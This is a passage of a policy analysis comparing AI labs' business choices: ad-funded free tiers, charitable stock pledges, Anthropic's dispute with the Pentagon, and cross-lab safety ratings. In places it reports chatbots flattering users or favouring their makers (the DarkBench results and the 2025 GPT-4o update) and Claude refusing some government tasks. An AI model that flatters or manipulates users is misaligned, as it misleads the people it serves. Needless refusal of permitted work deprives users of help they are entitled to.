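| ChatGPT | Subscriptions, sales to businesses, investors and ads | Ads below answers on the Free and Go plans |
| Claude | Sales to businesses and subscriptions | None |
| Gemini | Google's other businesses and subscriptions | Ads in search summaries, and steps toward ads in the chatbot |
| Meta AI | Meta's advertising business | Conversations help choose ads on Facebook and Instagram |

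The kind of customer a company serves explains this pattern better than its legal form does. OpenAI and Anthropic are both mission-driven labs, but they made opposite choices about ads, and OpenAI's is closer to those of Google and Meta. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have huge numbers of non-paying users, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. A conventional company with Anthropic's customers might well have refused ads too.

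### The arithmetic of a free tier

A simple formula shows when subscribers can cover the cost of free users. Let c be the monthly cost of serving a free user, a the monthly ad income from that user, and m the monthly profit on each paying user. If a share s of all users pay, the service breaks even when

s × m ≥ (1 − s) × (c − a).

The left side is the profit from paying users, and the right side is what free users cost after ad income. Solving for s gives the smallest share that has to pay:

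s ≥ (c − a) / (m + c − a).

Suppose, for illustration, that a free user costs $1 a month and a paying user brings in a monthly profit of $10. To break even without ads, the lab needs 9.1 percent of its users to pay. If ads bring in $0.50 a month per free user, that share drops to 4.8 percent. Ads that cover half the cost of a free user therefore let a lab serve twice as many free users for each subscriber.

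OpenAI has not published c or m, but its announcements allow a rough estimate of a. In August, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users and $1 billion in annualized ad revenue, or about 8 cents per user per month. At the December pace, it would be about 25 cents with the same number of users. Both figures understate what OpenAI earns from each person who sees ads, because the user count includes subscribers and people in countries without ads. With the illustrative cost and profit above, 25 cents would reduce the share of users who must pay from 9.1 percent to 7 percent.

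The 2030 forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, so $100 billion in ad revenue would be about $3 per user per month. If serving a free user still cost $1 a month, OpenAI would make $2 a month on each one and would not need subscribers to support them. OpenAI might spend the surplus on research or computing power, and the OpenAI Foundation would benefit as a shareholder, but widening access would no longer justify all of the ads.

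Anthropic uses profits from business customers instead of ads. If these profits come to B per user per month, the condition becomes s × m + B ≥ (1 − s) × c. With the same illustrative numbers and a B of $0.50, 4.5 percent of users must pay, almost the same as with 50 cents of ad income. Earning $0.50 per user from businesses is much easier for a lab with few free users. A service with a billion users would need $6 billion a year in business profits.

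A lab can also spend less on each free user by limiting messages or providing a smaller model. Anthropic wrote that it invests in its smaller models partly for this reason. Investors can also cover a shortfall for as long as they are willing.

s is fixed in the formula, but it actually depends on how the free version is designed. People have less reason to subscribe if the free version is generous and more reason if its ads are annoying.

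### Whether ads corrupt the advice

OpenAI's own evidence is reassuring but limited. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users dismissed few of the ads. It did not explain how it measured trust, how many people it asked or whom it compared them with. Ads were also new and fairly rare at the time.

Trust is a poor measure of whether advice is honest. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalized ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. The participants had trouble noticing the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. This suggests that ChatGPT's users might stay happy even if its answers were biased, but it is not evidence that they are, because OpenAI's rules forbid this design.

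A better test would be to ask the same questions from free accounts with ads on and off, and count how often the answers recommend advertisers. OpenAI's free option without ads makes this comparison possible, though researchers would have to account for that option's more limited tools.

Such a test could catch advertisers influencing individual answers, but it would miss gradual changes to the product. If OpenAI trained its next model in a way that happened to increase ad income, the answers would change for everyone, including users who see no ads. To detect this, researchers would have to track ChatGPT's recommendations over several years and compare them with those of an assistant that has no ads.

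A gradual shift toward shopping in ChatGPT's conversations is a more plausible danger than OpenAI selling answers, because OpenAI would lose a great deal if it were caught selling them. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as purchases, so OpenAI earns more when conversations lead to shopping. Its staff could encourage this without letting advertisers change any answers, for example by having ChatGPT offer help with purchases more often. To prevent this, OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent and to put trust before revenue, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it keeps these promises.

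The researcher who resigned in February over the ads feared this kind of manipulation. If OpenAI's strict rule for safety decisions does not cover advertising, the directors may weigh the ad revenue against that risk.

Refusing ads does not remove every conflict of interest. A lab that relies on subscriptions has a reason to flatter users so that they renew. Anthropic also charges many customers by usage, so it earns more from a long answer than from a short one. These customers can at least see what they are paying, and can leave if the answers are not worth it. Advertisers pay for ChatGPT's ads, so users have no bill in which they might notice a conflict.

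### Who can afford to go without ads

The strongest argument for ads is that somebody has to pay for free use, and a lab without ads may have to limit it. Anthropic concedes that its ad-free approach has tradeoffs and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It has said it may consider cheaper subscriptions and lower prices in some regions.

Claude reaches far fewer people than ChatGPT, but ads are not the reason. ChatGPT already had nearly 900 million weekly users, the vast majority of them not paying, when OpenAI was still planning to introduce ads, according to The Information. The audience has since passed 1 billion, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much ads contributed to that growth.

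OpenAI's claim that ads pay for better access is easier to test by looking at what free users get. Those who accept ads can send more messages and use more tools than those who refuse them, which fits the claim. But OpenAI sets both limits, so it may have made the ad-free option unattractive on purpose. It could strengthen its case by publishing how its limits for free users have changed since February.

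Whether people see ads also depends on what they can afford. Subscribers to expensive plans see none, while Go subscribers pay $8 a month and still see them. Advertisers generally pay more to reach people with money to spend, so ads will raise the least money in poor countries, where free access might matter most. OpenAI could use ad income from rich countries to support users elsewhere, but its advertising principles do not require this.

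Both labs also offer cheaper access to particular groups. Anthropic gives nonprofits a significant discount, has provided AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries, and has begun national education pilots with several governments. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that American schoolteachers could use a version of ChatGPT free until June 2027. EconoTimes reported that in December 2026 OpenAI offered California's state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage.

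These programs help people who might otherwise lack access, though they do little for people outside a school, charity or public office. The programs are weak evidence of a mission because software companies have long given discounts to schools, partly so that students will want the same products later.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The labs could also serve people who don't use their products by giving money away. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the problems AI causes. In March 2026 it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, according to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. Its first funding areas included Alzheimer's research, open health data, jobs and the effects of AI on children. The Foundation had already begun making grants to community organizations through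 its People-First AI Fund.

Not For Private Gain considers this too slow. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so $1 billion is about half a percent of it. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be about $10 billion for a stake this size. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to meet its commitment, but Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

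The Foundation's slow start is understandable, since it made its first full-time hires only in March, most of its wealth is in shares that do not yet trade publicly, and hasty grants could waste money. But if AI is about to transform the economy, as OpenAI believes, money that arrives in the 2040s will be too late for many of the problems the Foundation wants to address.

The campaign also worries that the Foundation will pay for things the company should fund itself. In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for workers.

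### Anthropic's stock pledges

On October 18, 2026, shortly before its share sale, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 percent of its shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as a new entity within the company. The board could add another 2 percent of shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 percent above a base level. Three days after the announcement, the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

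The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their own shares. About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their donations at a rate of up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic estimated that these commitments together would dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good, in an announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

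The fund is the most certain part of this. By the time of the share sale, Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into it, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could reduce or cancel them. They have not decided when or to whom they will give.

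The value of the pledges also depends on the share price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private price. At the price of the November share sale, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. A fall in the share price could shrink it just as quickly, which is a risk for charities that expand before they receive the money. Some are already preparing to expand, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

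Each new share Anthropic issues for charity reduces other shareholders' part of the company. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) notes that Anthropic reported a noncash expense for the gift. Few conventional companies would give away 5 percent of their stock just before going public. But the gift may also have helped Anthropic's reputation at a useful moment. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) points out that the company was preparing its share sale while the public was growing more hostile to AI.

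### Whether giving changes the product

Most of these gifts will not change ChatGPT or Claude. A grant for Alzheimer's research, for example, may save lives without affecting the chatbots' answers. The most likely exception is the OpenAI Foundation's plan to pay for independent model testing, stronger safety standards and research on how AI affects children. That work could pressure every lab to change its products, if the people doing it feel free to criticize OpenAI.

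Giving might also distract the Foundation from using its control rights over the company. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe all of the Foundation's duties. Not For Private Gain still found the remark worrying because he left out the Foundation's oversight of safety.

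The founders' pledges could affect Anthropic's products by changing what the founders gain from profit. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder who values each dollar of profit less chooses higher quality. Suppose a founder keeps 20 cents of each dollar and values the donated 80 cents half as much as money kept. Each dollar is then worth 60 cents to the founder, who chooses a quality of 3.3 instead of 2 under the same illustrative costs as before.

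But a founder who cares as much about the donations as about personal wealth would choose a quality of 2, the same as without a pledge. One who expects the donations to do enormous good might push even harder for profit and feel justified in doing so. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could reason the same way about ads, since higher ad revenue would raise the value of the shares that pay for their grants.

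## Customers and uses the labs refuse

A lab can also give up revenue by turning away a customer or forbidding a use. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their products for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI, also a mission-driven lab, signed a deal at nearly the same time.

### What Anthropic refused

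American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department had its own models, called Claude Gov, and looser rules than ordinary customers did. Anthropic allowed it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

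These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

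On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

On February 27, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's biggest suppliers of computing power, are military contractors, so the ban could have threatened much more than the company's defense sales.

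### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order and the ban on contractors | None |
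| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |
| Next step | Government's appeal of an earlier injunction, on hold until the D.C. ruling | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

The California ruling settled only part of the dispute. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists the California case as terminated but notes that the D.C. court had not yet ruled on the other designation. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court the designations are "distinct agency actions".

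According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic requested the rehearing on October 13, and the D.C. case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

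Lin decided that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The department had accepted the same two limits for two years and given Anthropic a high security clearance. Hegseth had also considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which would make little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur. The day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

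In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit thought the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was already under way. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had similarly called the refusal principled, "even noble", but not speech.

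Lin's account makes the incidents look less alarming. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation. Still, a military planner could reasonably want more certainty than a supplier's reassurance given after the operation has begun.

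Both rulings leave the department free to buy from someone else. They differ on whether it can also label a supplier a security risk for refusing its terms. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the D.C. decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the decision stands, refusing will be riskier for every lab, whatever its charter.

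### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that AllMind lists for February 2026. Anthropic estimated that the threatened punishment, if imposed in full, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

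The loss so far is probably much smaller, because starting on March 26 Lin blocked the measures she was reviewing. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By June, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan.

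Anthropic's annualized revenue nevertheless rose to $47 billion by May. It might have grown faster without the dispute, or the refusal might have attracted customers who admired it. When Amodei refused, he could not have known how the courts would rule or how customers would react. Hegseth had threatened the company two days earlier, so Amodei knowingly risked a large loss. The refusal is therefore one of the clearest examples of a costly decision by either lab.

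### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It has written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By this account, OpenAI obtained the same two limits that the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

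The contract language OpenAI published was narrower than that. It let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The company said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

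Even with that protection, the weapons limit depends on rules the government had already written. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the two uses whether or not they were legal. Amodei had argued in the negotiations that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a promise to obey current law does little to address his concern.

OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keep security-cleared staff involved. This could give it a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", but he may have been biased because OpenAI had just won over Anthropic's customer.

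If the department accepted real limits from OpenAI, it is unclear why it rejected Anthropic's. OpenAI's terms may have been weaker, or the department may have been angry with Anthropic for arguing in public, as Lin found. Both explanations could be true.

The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship with all four. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the records also show the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI responded that the phrase was not in the final signed contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026).

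The request is weak evidence that OpenAI abandoned its limits. A military analyst may need to ask about explosives or disease outbreaks, and a model that refuses such questions is of little use. Anthropic also reduced unnecessary refusals for government users while keeping its two prohibitions.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed the Pentagon deal or whether the company treated the deal as a safety issue. On safety issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

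### Google's promises and xAI's consent

Google, a conventional company, has made two promises about military AI. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a commitment that Google would not use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. The founders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

Google made the second promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company decided not to renew its contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed this pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, one of the DeepMind founders who had negotiated the 2014 commitment, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in developing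 AI.

Google's history shows that a conventional company can turn down military work when its staff object strongly enough. It also shows how easily such a company can reverse that decision, since no trustee or outside body had the power to hold Google to either promise. Hassabis's part in the 2025 announcement suggests that keeping a founder in charge is not a reliable safeguard either.

Anthropic's limits are vulnerable in the same way. They come from a usage policy rather than the charter, so the company's managers could probably relax them without amending the charter.

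xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in February 2026, shortly before Anthropic's deadline. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. He was trying to put pressure on the company, so his remark is weak evidence of what those suppliers had said in private.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

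One objection to Anthropic's limits is that nobody elected Amodei, whereas voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts can restrain it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin described the department's position that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. If every supplier added its own conditions, the military would have to fight under each company's rules. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The objection matters even to people who like Anthropic's two limits, because another supplier could use the same power to impose limits they hate.

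Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell something is different from setting defense policy. The company's lawyer argued that the government can choose not to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and Amodei said the limits were based on that knowledge, not on second-guessing military operations.

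This reply works better for weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer that says its product might kill the wrong people is giving a technical opinion about safety. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its main concern was that AI would make mass surveillance too effective. That is a political judgment, on which an AI company has no special authority. The company can still decline to take part, as a person with the same objection could.

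The argument also depends on the government being able to switch suppliers. If one lab had a far better model than the others, or if all the labs imposed the same limits, a refusal would in effect determine what the military could do. In 2026, however, the department had several suppliers and moved most of its AI work within months.

### The structure or the founders

Of Anthropic's costly decisions, its refusal comes closest to passing the stricter test, in which a conventional rival in a similar position chooses differently. xAI apparently accepted the term that Anthropic rejected. But OpenAI also reached a deal, even though its directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's directors do, so a mission-driven structure was not enough to lead to a refusal.

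The public evidence suggests that Anthropic's managers were behind the refusal. Amodei negotiated with the department and announced the decision, and nothing public shows that the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) pressed him to refuse. The charter's commitment to the long-term benefit of humanity is not enough to explain the refusal either, since the surveillance limit protects only Americans.

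Anthropic told the court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". This statement directly links the refusal to the mission, but Anthropic was suing the government and had good reason to present itself as principled. The founders also wrote that purpose, so their own values and the charter would have supported the same choice.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form probably made the decision easier to defend, because Anthropic's directors did not need a business reason to accept the loss. Directors of a conventional company would have needed one, but they could have argued that giving in would drive away AI researchers, who are hard to replace. Many researchers care about military uses, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case.

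The founders probably would have refused the Pentagon's terms under an ordinary charter too, as long as they controlled the company. The structure would matter more if a later chief executive wanted to accept the terms and the trustees had to decide whether to replace directors who agreed. Anthropic's new public shareholders may make that situation more likely, since many of them would presumably welcome a deal that ended the dispute.

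## Product tests and safety ratings across labs

The Pentagon made roughly the same demand of several labs, so their answers were easy to compare. Researchers can make similar comparisons by giving several labs' models the same prompts or by grading the labs' practices against the same criteria. These comparisons also cover things that labs would rather not announce. OpenAI's products often behave more like Google's than like Anthropic's. The two mission-driven labs lead more clearly in what they publish about their models' dangers.

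### Flattery and manipulative design

DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, was an early test of whether chatbots manipulate their users. It has 660 prompts in six categories. Some test whether a model favors its maker's products, for example, and others test whether it flatters users or acts like a friend to keep them coming back. AI models judged whether each reply showed the unwanted behavior. Across 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, the share of replies that did ranged from 30 to 61 percent. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates, and OpenAI's were in the same range as those of its conventional rivals.

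The judges were models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and may have been lenient toward replies in their own style. The labs have since replaced all the models in the test, so the results are better evidence about chatbots in 2024 than about current ones.

One of OpenAI's most visible product failures of 2025 was a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. On April 25, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

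OpenAI at first went with users' approval of the update, even though the update wasn't good for them. It then withdrew the update despite its good results in trials. But examples of absurd praise were already spreading online, so a conventional company would also have had good reason to withdraw it. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board took part in releasing or withdrawing the update.

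That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI may have done this to respect customers' wishes or to protect its subscription income, and its motive can't be determined from the decision alone.

Labs publish little research on problems like these. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on generative AI from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft up to March 2025. Only 4 percent dealt with high-stakes risks of products in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice. The share was slightly higher for university researchers, at 6 percent, though they have far less access to data on how people use the products.

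### Companions, adult content and children

In an August 2025 interview, Sam Altman cited OpenAI's decision not to put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as one that was good for the world but did not help the company win. xAI had added flirtatious animated companions to its chatbot, Grok, the month before. For a short time, therefore, the two companies behaved as a defender of mission-driven structures would predict.

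That October, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, a date OpenAI later missed. He presented the change as treating adults like adults. An adult who asks for erotica is not obviously worse off for getting it, so OpenAI's mission doesn't clearly rule it out. The stronger objections are that age checks may fail to keep children out and that some users may come to depend on a chatbot for intimacy. Altman's August example still counts against OpenAI, because he had described holding back as a sacrifice and then planned to end much of that restraint within months.

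Conventional companies went further. Families had sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta later let its own bots do more in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic banned sexually explicit content in 2025 and required Claude's users to be adults. As with advertising, Anthropic gave up little because it had few consumers to lose. The size of each company's consumer business may explain these choices just as well as its legal form does.

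### Safety benchmarks and reported harms

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a broader comparison of how AI products behave. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. That was too early for the Hugging Face breach to affect OpenAI's grades.

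The index's Current Harms domain, one of six, covers test results and real incidents. The test results come from several benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts that researchers give to every model. They measure, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests, stays honest under pressure and follows rules drawn from regulations and company policies. The reviewers also considered privacy, the labeling of AI-made content, military use and how each company responded when its products caused harm.

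Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D−, and xAI an F. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, received a C− even though neither publishes a safety framework. Meta publishes one but scored lower than both, so good safety documents do not guarantee a safe product.

The incidents lowered several grades. Reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used Grok to mass-produce child sexual abuse material and create fake nude images of real people, including minors. They called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury verdict. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. Google faces lawsuits over its connection to Character.AI.

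ChatGPT would face more lawsuits than Claude even if the two were equally safe, because it has many more users. xAI has far fewer users than OpenAI, Google or Meta but had the worst grade of the four, so audience size is a weaker explanation for its result.

The reviewers who gave Anthropic a higher grade credited its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but objected to "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits, because a human made the final decision. The limits Anthropic defended therefore left room for uses that many people would consider harmful.

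The institute acknowledges that its benchmarks probably understate harm. They do not capture psychosis, self-harm or the loss of independent thinking very well. One reviewer argued that some of the worst harms, including suicides, occur because training models to please people works "too well". A chatbot that agrees with a distressed user could pass an ordinary safety test because the user never asks for anything forbidden.

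### Four ratings of company practices

Researchers have found it easier to grade what companies write down. The Future of Life Institute's index does this in its other domains, and three other studies focus on it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Frameworks scored higher for firm promises than for saying the company "may consider" doing something.

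*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data or the results of their risk tests.

The fourth rating tracks the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies, not including xAI, made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

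| Company | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index | Transparency | White House commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 (C+) | 46 of 100 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 (C) | 35 of 100 | 83% |
| Google | 20% | 2.01 (C) | 41 of 100 | 77% |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 (D+) | 31 of 100 | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 (F) | 14 of 100 | Not scored |

The mission-driven labs come first and second in three of the four columns, but some of the gaps mean little. In the last column, OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 items, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. The two people who scored each item initially disagreed about a quarter of the time, so a different pair of scorers could easily have reversed the order.

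### What the mission-driven labs disclose

Overall scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggest that a lab's legal structure makes no difference to its transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic average 40.5, and the other 11 companies average 40.7. IBM, a conventional company, came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history. IBM and the next two companies all sell mainly to businesses, and business-focused developers earned about five times as many points as others for disclosing what went into their models.

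The results look different when broken down by topic. The table gives the share of items each company satisfied in four areas of the transparency index.

| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks of the model | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Measures to reduce those risks | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| How the company acquired training data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
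| Computing power used | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |

Both mission-driven labs disclosed much more about risks than their three conventional rivals did. Wan and colleagues note that publishing risks can expose a company to lawsuits, so the two labs accepted some legal risk on the subject closest to their missions. However, they disclosed no more than Google or Meta about training data and nothing about computing power. Copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about data, and a company's computing power may be one of its main advantages over competitors.

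This is some of the better evidence that a mission affects what labs do. It resembles Horwitz's finding that a hospital's type of owner mattered most for unprofitable services. But each of the first two rows covers only five items, so the gap between 60 and 20 percent is two disclosures. IBM also satisfied every item on risks, which shows that a conventional company can be just as open if its managers want to be.

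The White House study shows a similar pattern. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose published tests covered every risk named in the commitments. Sharing models with government testers takes time and may delay a release, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities than another written policy.

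A company can become less open while its legal structure stays the same. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) compares the six companies that Stanford's transparency index has scored every year. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last among them, and OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled throughout, fell from second to fifth. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, according to Stanford CRFM. The researchers replaced more than half of the index's items for 2025, so the lower scores are partly due to stricter criteria, though these applied to every company. Anthropic rose from fourth to second. It prepared a report for the researchers in 2024 but not in 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Meta all did.

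### Frameworks and the promise to pause

The gap between mission-driven labs and the rest is clearest in their safety frameworks. The best score outside OpenAI and Anthropic was 24 percent, for the framework of the Abu Dhabi company G42, which the study's authors had helped to write. Luck is a poor explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic taking the top two of 12 places, because two labs chosen at random would do so only one time in 66.

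A more likely explanation is the shared history of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the companies have long recruited from the same small group of researchers, who would probably write similar rules anywhere. Specializing in AI doesn't explain the gap, since Cohere and Magic also specialize in it and scored 8 and 11 percent.

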